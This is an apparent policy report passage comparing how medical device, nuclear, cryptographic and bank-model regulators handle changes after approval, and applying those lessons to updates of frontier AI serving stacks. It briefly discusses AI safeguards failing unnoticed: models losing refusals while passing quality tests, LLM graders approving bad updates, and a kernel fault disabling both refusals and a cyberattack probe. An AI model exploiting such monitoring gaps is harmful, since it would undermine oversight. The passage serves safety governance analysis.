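The third question is whether the change creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not already control. Significant harm means death, permanent impairment, or an injury that needs professional medical treatment. In one FDA example, a manufacturer adds a measurement to a brain monitor. An error in the new calculation could lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, so the manufacturer needs a new 510(k). Removing a measurement that doctors don't use creates no such risk. Software faults are systematic, which makes their probability hard to estimate. In that case, the FDA tells manufacturers to judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone.

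The manufacturer then asks whether it is adding or altering a risk control, meaning a protection against significant harm. The FDA describes a surgical robot that stops if its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. Surgeons find needless stops distracting, so the manufacturer wants fewer. If the manufacturer widens the permitted movement of the instrument's tip, it needs a new 510(k), even though its own analysis found the wider limit safe. If it calculates the movement more accurately and keeps the old limit, it can go on to the fourth question. A developer that wants its input filter to block fewer harmless requests has a similar choice. It can loosen the filter's threshold, or it can make the filter more accurate while still meeting the old detection target.

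A change that improves a safety feature may still need review. In one FDA example, a manufacturer replaces an infusion pump's single blockage alarm with two that give more information. The change needs a new 510(k) because patients could suffer significant harm if the new alarms failed. The FDA is more lenient when existing controls already handle the risk and the manufacturer only adds a redundant one, such as printing a patient's name on every page of a report.

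The fourth question is whether the change could significantly affect clinical function or performance. In two of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer makes a laboratory analyser faster. One gains 20% by shortening the time that samples react with chemicals, which could alter the results, so it needs a new 510(k). The other gains 5% by moving samples to the testing area more quickly and only has to document the change. The FDA's reasoning depends much more on which step the manufacturer shortened than on the size of the gain. An AI developer can likewise speed up its service by computing with fewer bits, which can change the answer, or by delivering the same answer over a faster network.

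### Compilers, drivers and new hardware

Some changes are not supposed to affect what a device does. The FDA calls these "gray areas" and asks manufacturers to evaluate them carefully, because a poorly controlled one can alter the device in unexpected ways. An operating system upgrade, for example, may disturb the device's drivers or embedded code.

| Type of change | FDA's examples | What the manufacturer should weigh |
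|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A different compiler, programming language, driver or library | How complex the change is and how much code it requires the company to rewrite |
| Architecture | A new operating system, hardware platform or middleware | The extent of the change and its effect on performance |
| Core algorithm | The alarm algorithm in a monitor or motor control in a pump | Performance; a complete rewrite may need a new 510(k) even with the same claims |
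| Reengineering and refactoring | Rebuilding old software; reorganising code without changing its function | Complexity and the effect on risk controls |
| Cosmetic | A new company logo on every screen | Usually nothing further, even if many software modules change |

The FDA's example of an infrastructure change is moving from the programming language C to the similar C++. The company may have to write little new code if the syntax stays close to the original, but it will probably need a new 510(k) if it also reorganises the program around a different style of programming. The FDA also suggests looking at the test scripts, because heavy revisions may be a sign that the infrastructure has changed more than the engineers realised, although updating a script does not by itself require a submission.

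This test leaves more to judgement than the aviation rule, under which a developer compares the object code from the old and new compilers. It also relies on rewrites being small and code being modular, which are both weak reassurance for a language model. Xin and colleagues found that even dividing a kernel's work differently can alter the output. The FDA says modular design makes unintended effects on other parts of the code less likely, but nearly every answer from a language model passes through the same few kernels, so a fault in one is hard to contain.

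### Passing tests and adding up small changes

A change needs a new 510(k) if the manufacturer's assessment shows that it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even if the device then passes every routine test. A manufacturer that decides not to submit may have to reverse that decision if a test gives an unexpected result.

The argument for this, even when the tests are thorough, is that routine tests reflect the risks of the old device and may miss a new one. Kadadekar's "hidden-danger" models, for example, passed quality tests after losing many of their refusals. The drawback is delay. The consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* puts the median time to clearance for AI-enabled devices at 142 days. If every weekly change to a serving stack had to wait that long, about 20 would be in the queue at any time.

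The FDA also tells manufacturers to compare each changed device with the one it last cleared, not only with the previous version. Suppose an AI developer allows its model's refusal rate to fall by up to one percentage point, and each update lowers it by 0.3 points. Every update stays within the limit when compared with the previous version, but by the fourth, the total loss from the baseline is 1.2 points, which exceeds it. Once the combined effect of a manufacturer's changes crosses the regulatory threshold, the manufacturer has to submit a new 510(k), which should also describe the smaller changes made since the last clearance.

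When a manufacturer makes several changes at once, it should assess them both separately and together. This rule would have suited Claude Code's instruction to write shorter answers, which caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt.

All of this depends on good records. The FDA expects a manufacturer to know which versions of off-the-shelf software its device contains, even though it doesn't expect a 510(k) to list the version of a printer driver.

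### Approving a change before anyone makes it

Separate submissions are a poor fit for AI software that its maker expects to retrain repeatedly. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe future changes when they first apply to sell a device. Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the US device statute. The section lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a device, and the manufacturer can then make changes consistent with the plan without a new submission.

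The statute covers devices in general. For devices with AI, the FDA describes what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that this text, issued in December, kept the main requirements of the earlier draft and broadened its title from machine learning to AI. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the reissued version, with the same three-part plan, decision chart and six example devices as in the December text.

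A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. If a manufacturer switches compilers and correctly concludes that the switch could not significantly affect the device, it records the decision and doesn't need a plan. The FDA's list of changes suitable for a plan includes retraining, different compatible hardware, updated operating systems and updated cloud infrastructure. Plans can therefore cover changes similar to those made to a frontier model's serving stack.

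### What a plan contains

The first part, the Description of Modifications, lists a limited number of specific changes and the reason for each. The manufacturer states how often it expects to make them, whether software or people will install them, and whether every device will receive the same update. For instance, a hospital might get a version adjusted to its own patients. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests that the manufacturer set firm limits on what they can change.

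The second part is the Modification Protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update releases.

The manufacturer fixes the performance evaluation's study design, measurements, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. It compares the modified device with both the original and the most recent version, and checks that the change hasn't damaged features it wasn't meant to affect. The manufacturer has to keep the test data away from the update's developers, and the FDA asks how it will stop them from learning too much about a test set through repeated use. An AI developer that checks every update with the same few hundred harmful prompts would have the same problem.

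The manufacturer must also commit to what it will do after a failure. If a change misses its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Without this rule, a company could keep repeating a noisy test until the change passed by chance.

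The update procedures cover installation, cybersecurity checks, label changes, what the manufacturer will tell users, and monitoring after release. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

The FDA wants to trace every planned change to the methods that support it, and suggests a table with a row for each change and a column for each of the protocol's four subjects. Two changes may share a method, such as a release procedure, but each must have a specific performance test. The table makes gaps easy to see. If a manufacturer lists "new cloud infrastructure" but can't name a test for it, the change isn't ready for the plan.

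In the third part, the Impact Assessment, the manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol's tests control those risks. The manufacturer compares the device after each change with the original, then describes how the changes affect each other and the combined effect of making them all.

### A patient monitor under a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is a program for intensive care units. It monitors signals such as heart activity and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer has an authorised plan to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version must give significantly fewer of them, and its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) must stay within a fixed margin of the original's.

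The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and the manufacturer tests both versions on 1,000 recorded episodes. The original detects 920, including 40 that the retrained version misses. The retrained version detects 912, including 32 that the original misses. The observed loss is 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 0.9. Even the largest loss in that interval is within the margin. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can update the label, inform users, document the change and release it without a new submission.

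With 100 episodes and the same proportions, the interval would be about three times as wide and would include a loss of 6 points. The update would fail because the manufacturer would have too little evidence to rule out an unacceptable loss, so a margin fixed in advance gives the manufacturer a reason to test enough cases.

The fixed comparison matters again at the next update. If a second retraining caused a further loss of 2.5 points, that loss alone would be smaller than the margin, but the total loss of 3.3 points would exceed it.

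In the FDA's next version of the example, retraining leaves the false alarm rate and sensitivity unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission, even though the device has become more useful.

Likewise, a plan that tested only an AI agent's refusals would not cover the abilities the agent gains from a larger token budget. But in the FDA's example, the manufacturer wants to make a new claim, which alerts the regulator to the new ability. An AI developer is unlikely to advertise that its model has become better at attacking networks, so a plan for an AI service would need capability tests to detect such gains.

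### What a plan can't include, and the cost of departing from it

By law, every change under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. In general, the change must also keep the device within its indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. A device cleared through a 510(k) must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA thinks it could rarely judge in advance whether a device would be safe for a new purpose.

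Another of its examples is a program that analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. The manufacturer's plan covers support for more smartphones and tablets if their cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer tests two new phones, finds that the program's performance is statistically equivalent to the baseline, and releases the update. Adding support for a heat-sensing camera would require a new submission because the plan doesn't include that technology. So would releasing a version for patients to use themselves, because it would introduce risks the plan doesn't address. The plan doesn't need to name future phones because it defines the acceptable hardware and the result the program must achieve on it.

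Following the approved method matters as much as making an approved change. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard (the accepted measure of the right answer) from the one in its protocol. The FDA concludes that the manufacturer needs a new submission.

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could have it seized or seek an injunction. The manufacturer may skip a planned change or send the FDA a separate submission for it. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too.

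Section 515C also requires another manufacturer that uses the device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later 510(k). Without this rule, a device could lose some performance within its approved margin, and the next company's product could be compared with that weaker version and lose a little more.

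*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the manufacturer of Fibresolve, a lung disease program, updated it under a plan the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original's preset targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The manufacturer kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the update was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients.

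### The European rule

In Europe, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices deal with a notified body, an organisation that a government designates to assess products. *On Medical Device Software CE Compliance and Conformity Assessment* (2021) describes how this worked under the EU's old Medical Device Directive. The manufacturer had to assess each change, classify it as substantial or non-substantial, and document the decision. If a change might affect the device's conformity with the essential requirements, the manufacturer had to classify it as substantial and report it to the notified body. The official list of substantial changes was considerably longer than the list of non-substantial ones. The paper treats the approval process as a barrier to continuous software releases.

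The EU's Medical Device Regulation has since replaced the directive. If a notified body has assessed a device's technical documentation, Annex IX of the regulation requires that body to approve changes that could affect the device's safety and performance or its conditions of use. Read literally, this covers more changes than the FDA's test because it omits the word "significantly". A compiler switch with a small possible effect on performance might therefore only need to be documented in the United States but need approval in Europe.

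The wording in both systems is open to dispute. *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) reports that professionals do not fully agree on what makes a software change substantial. According to the paper, a proposal by the UK's medicines and devices regulator to adopt change-control plans is a step towards settling the question. The EU AI Act separately provides for changes that a developer determines in advance.

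### How widely manufacturers use plans

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service. Plans are still uncommon among them. Innolitics counted 295 clearances in 2025, of which 30 (about 10%) included an authorised plan. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers had no plan, which the researchers called a "missed opportunity" to improve performance.

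The work involved may be one reason for the low share. Lawyers quoted in Eglovitch's *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* (2025) warned companies not to underestimate how long a plan takes to prepare. The benefit is also uncertain. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review* reports that outsiders have had little evidence of whether plans save as much time as their sponsors hoped. But the low share does not prove that plans work badly, because a manufacturer that expects no significant changes has no reason to write one, and manufacturers can only plan for changes they foresee.

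Supporters expect plans to matter more as AI devices change more often. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, argues that without well-designed plans, repeated submissions could delay improvements that would benefit patients.

### Generative models and automatic graders

Regulators' experience so far is with systems narrower than a general-purpose language model. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. Its plan guidance draws mostly on machine-learning devices with measurable tasks, such as detecting a misplaced feeding tube on an X-ray. A manufacturer can calculate such a device's sensitivity against known answers, but there is no single measure of that kind for a chatbot that answers open-ended medical questions.

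On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The paper contains 26 questions for the public, and the FDA (2026) accepted comments until 19 October. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a generative AI device can change through its underlying model, prompts, retrieval, guardrails or orchestration (the software that coordinates its steps). These are largely the layers that an AI developer revises after release.

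A device maker that builds on another company's model may not control every change, because the supplier could change the model or the way it runs. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) notes that monitoring after release may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own system. The FDA also asks about master files for foundation models. Suppliers already use master files to give the FDA confidential information that device makers can rely on without seeing it. A supplier's file would help with hidden infrastructure changes only if the supplier kept it up to date.

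Language models that judge the output of medical AI and help to select changes raise another difficulty. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's plan guidance calls for justified reference standards and separate test data but sets no validation thresholds for such judges. A manufacturer could follow its protocol exactly and still approve a bad update because the judge was wrong. The errors that Kadadekar found by reading flagged answers suggest that this is a practical concern.

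In its discussion paper, the FDA extends its expectations about independent human adjudicators to language-model ones, suggests rerunning benchmarks on modified devices, and asks how manufacturers should evaluate an AI agent that supervises another system. But it does not specify the evidence needed for a change that a judge has selected. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any such change under their plan, but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether this is feasible or beneficial.

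People also disagree about whether the FDA has enough legal power to oversee AI devices. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify what changes to its authority it would need to do so. Others think the present law is flexible enough. Congress has since asked the agency to assess its powers to monitor AI devices after release, and in September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure their performance in real use. This monitoring matters for plans because manufacturers test updates on stored data before release, and a fault that depends on the conditions of use, as Anthropic's routing error did, may appear only afterwards.

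## Thresholds used for nuclear plants, cryptographic modules and bank models

Because no regulator has enough staff to approve every change to equipment or software already in use, the rules for nuclear plants, encryption software and bank models leave most changes to the company. Each set of rules also has a feature that the aviation and medical rules lack. Operators of US nuclear plants compare a change with a written analysis of possible accidents. Vendors of encryption software may claim that it still complies on a platform nobody has tested, but the validation programme does not vouch for the result. European banks calculate percentages that help determine whether a change needs permission.

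### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

The operator of a US nuclear plant has to maintain a final safety analysis report. It describes the plant, the accidents that could happen there and the calculations showing that the plant would withstand them. Under the rule 10 CFR 50.59, the operator may change the plant or its procedures without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change doesn't affect the technical specifications in its licence and meets none of eight criteria. As eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, sets them out, the operator needs a licence amendment if the change would:

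- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report analyses;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
- make possible a different type of accident from any in the report;
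- make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation that the report uses.

The operator first screens each proposal to see whether it needs this evaluation. It does if it affects a function described in the report, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a manual for inspectors, extends this to components that aren't in the report, if changing them could harm a function described there. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not ignore a change to a kernel just because the kernel isn't in the system card.

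The rule gives no number for "more than a minimal increase". The NRC (1999) revised the rule after operators had applied the earlier criteria inconsistently. Under the revised rule, an operator doesn't have to prove that the chance of a malfunction is unchanged, but it has to justify calling any increase minimal. It can use qualitative assessments and engineering judgement to do so.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) proposed letting operators support a claim about accident frequency or malfunctions with a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the estimated chances of many separate failures. Operators would calculate how much the change raised the frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. They would also have to preserve the plant's safety margins and layers of protection. Patel (2026), in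 *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described the 553-page package in July.

The proposal was not yet final on 22 October, when the NRC completed its first major reactor rule under the same executive order. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that the completed rule lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors if they identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. An AI developer relying on tests of an earlier snapshot of its model could list the differences in the same way. But the developer would have no accepted equivalent of a core damage frequency, because a refusal rate on test prompts doesn't give the yearly chance of serious harm.

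The questions about new accidents and malfunctions are easier to adapt. Connecting an AI agent to a new network could make a new type of accident possible. To notice this, the developer needs a written list of the harms it evaluated and the conditions it assumed. The NRC limits "a different type" to new accidents similar in frequency and significance to those already in the report, so operators don't have to seek approval for every remote possibility.

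### Changing the method of evaluation

An operator could also make its plant look safer by changing the calculation. It therefore needs approval to alter its method unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same". Under the inspectors' manual, results are essentially the same if they fall within the margin of error needed for that type of analysis, even if the plant now looks slightly safer. The operator also needs approval to adopt a different method, unless the NRC has already approved that method for that use.

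In comments on guidance for the rule, published by the NRC, a reviewer suggested an example that resembles a change in a serving stack. An operator runs the same method on a workstation instead of a mainframe, and the results always differ by less than 1%. The reviewer considered the results essentially the same because the difference was smaller than the method's margin of error.

An AI developer could apply similar reasoning to a kernel if it had first worked out how much numerical error was acceptable. The reasoning would be dangerous for a small refusal test if the developer used the test's sampling error as the margin. With 50 prompts and a 95% refusal rate, the usual 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so a serious loss of refusals could fall within it.

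NRC staff also concluded in 1997 that an operator judging a change has to analyse the plant before and after it with the same valid method, rather than compare an old result from one method with a new result from another. An AI developer that replaces its kernels and its automatic grader together would likewise have to regrade the baseline's answers with the new grader to tell whether the model or the grading had changed.

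The 2026 proposal would relax the restriction on methods by having the NRC approve an operator's programme for validating a method and estimating its uncertainty. The operator could then make changes within that programme without a separate review. Like the FDA's change-control plans, this would shift the regulator's focus from each change to the process for checking them.

### Replacing analog controls with software

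Operators apply the same criteria when they replace analog controls with digital ones or update digital equipment. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps with separate analog controllers, and its safety report assumes that no single fault will stop both. The operator wants to install two identical digital controllers.

Each new controller may be less likely to fail than the old one. But the new controllers run the same software, so one bug could stop both pumps at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. This would produce a different result from the single-pump failure in the report, so the operator has to show that it is sufficiently unlikely or apply for a licence amendment. NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2020) points operators to advice on writing qualitative assessments of this likelihood.

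The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, wrote the industry's guide, *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020). In an earlier version, the institute claimed that a malfunction could have a different result only if a safety analysis had already evaluated it. The NRC rejected this because the lack of an earlier analysis doesn't show that the new result is harmless, and the institute then revised the guide. Similarly, an AI developer can't treat a danger as unchanged merely because it never tested for that danger at the baseline.

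Claude Fable 5.1 could also have a common-cause failure, because a faulty kernel could weaken both the model's refusals and the probe that screens for cyberattacks. A developer that treated these safeguards as independent would underestimate the chance of both failing.

### When operators judge their own changes

The main weakness of 10 CFR 50.59 is that the operator decides whether its own change meets the criteria. The NRC (1997) connected lessons from problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut to how operators controlled changes. Inspectors later found that some operators had evaluated digital upgrades inconsistently and poorly documented their answers to the eight questions.

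Some of the guidance was also contradictory. One industry guide automatically required a full evaluation of every change to the controls and displays used by plant staff, while another did not. The NRC lets operators follow either guide for digital upgrades but doesn't endorse combining selected parts of both. This makes it harder for operators to choose the more convenient guide for each question.

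The rule also requires a written evaluation explaining why each change needs no amendment. The operator keeps records of changes to the plant until its licence ends, and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. Inspectors can then challenge a decision, though possibly long after the operator has made the change.

Small increases can still add up, because the rule treats the safety report as if it already included earlier changes. The operator therefore compares each new proposal only with the current plant, whereas the FDA also has manufacturers compare a device with the version it last cleared. The fixed design limits on the radiation barriers restrict this buildup, because exceeding or altering one always requires an amendment.

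### Moving encryption software to an untested platform

FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages keys. A laboratory tests a module, and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program issues its certificate. For software, the certificate lists the operating environments where the laboratory tested it, such as a specific operating system and processor.

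The *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency that helps run the programme, lists a full submission and 11 narrower routes for later changes. These include routes for changes that do not affect security, repairs for known vulnerabilities, updates to the operating environment, and environments that the vendor merely affirms. The 2025 version of the manual lets a vendor combine this last kind of submission with certain other updates.

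Slides from the International Cryptographic Modules Conference (2015) describe how affirmation worked under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. If a vendor moved a module to a new platform without changing the code and followed the porting rules, the module kept its validated status without retesting. The vendor named the new platform in the module's security policy, a document describing the module and its use, but the certificate did not list the platform. The policy also had to state that the programme "makes no statement as to the correct operation of the module" on that platform.

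When someone moves a cryptographic module to a platform the laboratory didn't test, its test results no longer apply to the system in use, but the programme doesn't withdraw the module's validation. The vendor takes responsibility for the claim that the module still works, and buyers can check which platforms the laboratory tested.

AI has a similar problem when one company hosts another's model. The developer may have evaluated the weights on one kind of chip, while the host runs them on another with different serving software. Under a scheme like this one, the system card would list the tested environments. The host could add its own environment, marked as affirmed but untested, so customers would know that the published refusal rate was only a prediction for that service.

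The host's claim would be weaker than a cryptography vendor's, however, because a vendor affirming a new platform knows how its own module works, while a host may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model. Affirmation also assumes that the code has not changed. A host that quantizes the weights has modified the model, so it shouldn't be able to use this route. Abraham and Bucknall found that few hosts publish their number formats, so customers often can't tell whether a host has quantized the model.

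Encryption also has exact answers, so self-tests of a module's algorithms, for which NIST sets requirements, commonly encrypt known data and check the result against a stored answer. Such a test should catch calculation errors after a module is moved to a new platform, but it can't show whether the platform supplies the unpredictable random numbers that secure keys depend on. An AI developer could publish reference prompts with expected token probabilities and a tolerance for each. A host that ran them at several batch sizes might catch a gross fault like Anthropic's top-k bug, though it would still have to test refusals.

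wolfSSL, a company that makes cryptographic software, accuses some vendors of using affirmation as a loophole to avoid testing. It gives the example of software tested on Windows with an Intel chip and then compiled for a different operating system, VxWorks, on an ARM chip. It argues that nobody can predict without a test whether the software will behave in the same way, even if the code is identical. wolfSSL competes with other vendors, so it may gain from stricter rules. But its argument is even stronger for language models, given what Xin and colleagues found about kernel settings.

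The safeguards against this loophole are the ban on code changes, the missing entry on the certificate and the disclaimer. They make the lack of testing visible but don't replace the test, and a buyer who asks only whether a product is "FIPS validated" may never notice.

### Percentage thresholds for bank models

Banks hold capital to absorb losses on their loans. With a supervisor's permission, a European bank can use its own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much it would lose if they did. It uses these estimates to calculate its risk-weighted exposure amount, a total in which riskier loans count for more. A bank generally needs less capital when this amount is lower, so it has a reason to prefer a model that makes its loans look safer.

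The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes to these models into three groups. The version in force dates from July 2015. The regulation contains lists of changes by type, which can put a change in a stricter group whatever its size. It also sets these percentages:

| Effect of the change on risk-weighted exposures | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|
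| A fall of at least 1.5% for the whole banking group, or at least 15% for the loans the model covers | Get the supervisor's permission |
| A smaller fall that is still at least 5% for the loans the model covers | Notify the supervisor at least two months before |
| Any other effect | Notify the supervisor afterwards |

During the two months' notice, the supervisor can object and reclassify the change as one that needs permission.

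Take a bank with total risk-weighted exposures of €200 billion, of which its mortgage model covers €40 billion. A new version of the model would reduce the mortgage figure to €36.8 billion, a fall of €3.2 billion. The bank calculates two ratios:

3.2 / 40 = 8% of the exposures the model covers

3.2 / 200 = 1.6% of the bank's total

The 8% fall in the mortgage figure would require only advance notice, but the 1.6% fall in the total exceeds the 1.5% threshold, so the bank needs permission. If the new version reduced the mortgage figure by €2.4 billion, the falls would be 6% and 1.2%, and the bank would need to give only advance notice.

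For changes to an existing model, only reductions trigger these thresholds, because supervisors worry more about a bank holding too little capital than too much. For AI models, the harmful direction depends on the test, so a developer would have to watch for both falls in refusals and rises in dangerous capabilities.

The percentages also measure only the net effect. A new bank model could rate thousands of safe borrowers as risky and thousands of risky ones as safe while leaving total exposures unchanged. Opposite changes cancelled out similarly in Vitale's blocked migration.

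The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, addresses this problem in its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026). A change that fundamentally altered the ranking of borrowers or their distribution across risk grades would need permission, whatever its effect on capital. Each bank would define how to measure this. A developer could similarly set limits on both the net change in refusals and the flip rate.

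The EBA sent the draft to the Commission on 30 March 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). The draft keeps the 1.5%, 15% and 5% thresholds for model changes but shortens the list of changes that always need permission. The EBA found that the number of applications had strained supervisors and delayed improvements to models. Under the draft, a bank would still need permission to replace a simple linear model with a neural network, even if the capital figure didn't change.

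The draft also covers changes to the bank's own checks. A bank that removes a validation test without replacing it, or lowers the standard for passing, would have to notify its supervisor in advance. If it makes the checks stricter, it can report this afterwards. An AI developer that shortens its safety test suite could follow the same rule.

### Splitting one large change into small ones

Percentage thresholds give a bank a reason to divide a change into parts. The bank in the example could introduce its new mortgage model in two steps, each reducing exposures by €1.6 billion. The first step would lower the mortgage figure by 4% and the bank's total by 0.8%, and the second would lower them by almost the same percentages. If only the percentages counted, the bank could report both steps afterwards, even though the full change needs permission.

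Under the regulation, a bank may not split one material change into several smaller ones, and if it is unsure how to classify a change, it must choose the strictest category that might apply. Under the draft, a bank would have to count modifications of the same kind as one change, even if it applied them to different loans at different times. It would also have to combine different modifications that it made simultaneously. The bank's internal validators would check the classification.

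But the draft makes an exception for changes that take more than a year to introduce. A bank could split such a change into phases to make the work more efficient, and compare each phase with the thresholds separately, if it notified the supervisor of the phased plan. The supervisor would at least see the whole change in the plan, but the bank might not need permission for the two-step mortgage model if it could justify the delay.

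The threshold can also miss a change shared by several models. The EBA would have banks apply the 1.5% threshold to each affected model separately. Suppose five models each cover €40 billion, and one change to a shared definition reduces each figure by €2.4 billion. Each reduction is 1.2% of the bank's total, so none reaches the threshold, but together they lower the total by 6%. The bank would only have to give advance notice, unless the type of change itself required permission. An AI company that installs the same kernel under several models would need to add up the effects on all of them to avoid this problem.

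## What current rules and company practice require for frontier models

AI rules mostly address changes in a model's training or purpose. The EU AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning products for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and another for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of work and include frontier models. If a company builds a tool on a frontier model to rank job applicants, the high-risk rules also apply to the tool.

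### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A "substantial modification" legally makes it a new system, which needs its own assessment. *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose.

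A change to the serving stack can meet this definition by itself. *Recital 128*, one of the explanatory passages that accompany the Act's articles, gives "change of operating system or software architecture" as an example. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, whereas the article requires an actual effect. If nobody has tested a new kernel, the uncertainty might be enough to require a new assessment under the recital's wording, but the article's wording would let the provider wait for evidence and give it little reason to look for any. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but can't override its articles, so a provider could defend the narrower reading.

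These rules do not yet apply to most of the systems they cover. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay them, and the law firm Arthur Cox gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, suggests what the guidelines could contain. The paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

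CERRE would count a change if new functions created or increased a risk, or if the system's performance, bias or robustness changed significantly. It sorts changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or human oversight. Its examples include new filters, added tools and revised system prompts that unlock new abilities. They do not include quantization, kernels or chips, but CERRE does not present the examples as a complete list.

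In one of CERRE's cases, a retailer uses AI to shortlist job applicants, and its personnel department lowers the cut-off score through the vendor's settings page. This changes who is shortlisted without changing any code or training data. CERRE leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. A developer that changes a model's sampling temperature would face much the same uncertainty.

CERRE also points to draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. Under that draft, a company considers whether a software update introduces new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. This test would work well for a change that connects an AI agent to a new network, but less well for a new kernel, whose effect on refusals is hard to predict.

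A provider that needs a new conformity assessment could repeat only part of the evaluation, but it would need good reasons for leaving tests out. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which CERRE summarises, does not require a company to repeat tests of anything the modification leaves unaffected.

### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid a new assessment by including the change in the original one. The recital describes this exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. The exemption in Article 3's definition is broader and covers any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the original assessment. A provider could therefore try to include a second type of chip or an 8-bit number format from the start. CERRE calls the breadth of the original assessment a strategic choice, because a broad assessment takes more work at first but leaves fewer later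 changes that need a new one.

A planned change to one AI system can still make another perform worse. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first vendor retrains its system under a plan it declared in advance, making the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores unlike those its vendor validated it on, so its alarms may get worse even though it has not been changed. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

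The same thing could happen inside a single AI service. A planned change in number format could pass every test of the model's answers and still make a probe like the one in Claude Fable 5.1 less reliable.

The high-risk rules fit an ordinary chat service poorly. CERRE explains that such a service has no initial conformity assessment for a defined purpose, so there is no baseline for judging a modification. It usually comes under these rules because of a new use. If a company builds a tool that connects to a general-purpose system and ranks applicants' CVs, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the underlying serving stack hasn't changed. The company then also depends on the general-purpose system's developer to tell it about changes that could affect its own assessment.

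### The compute threshold for modified models

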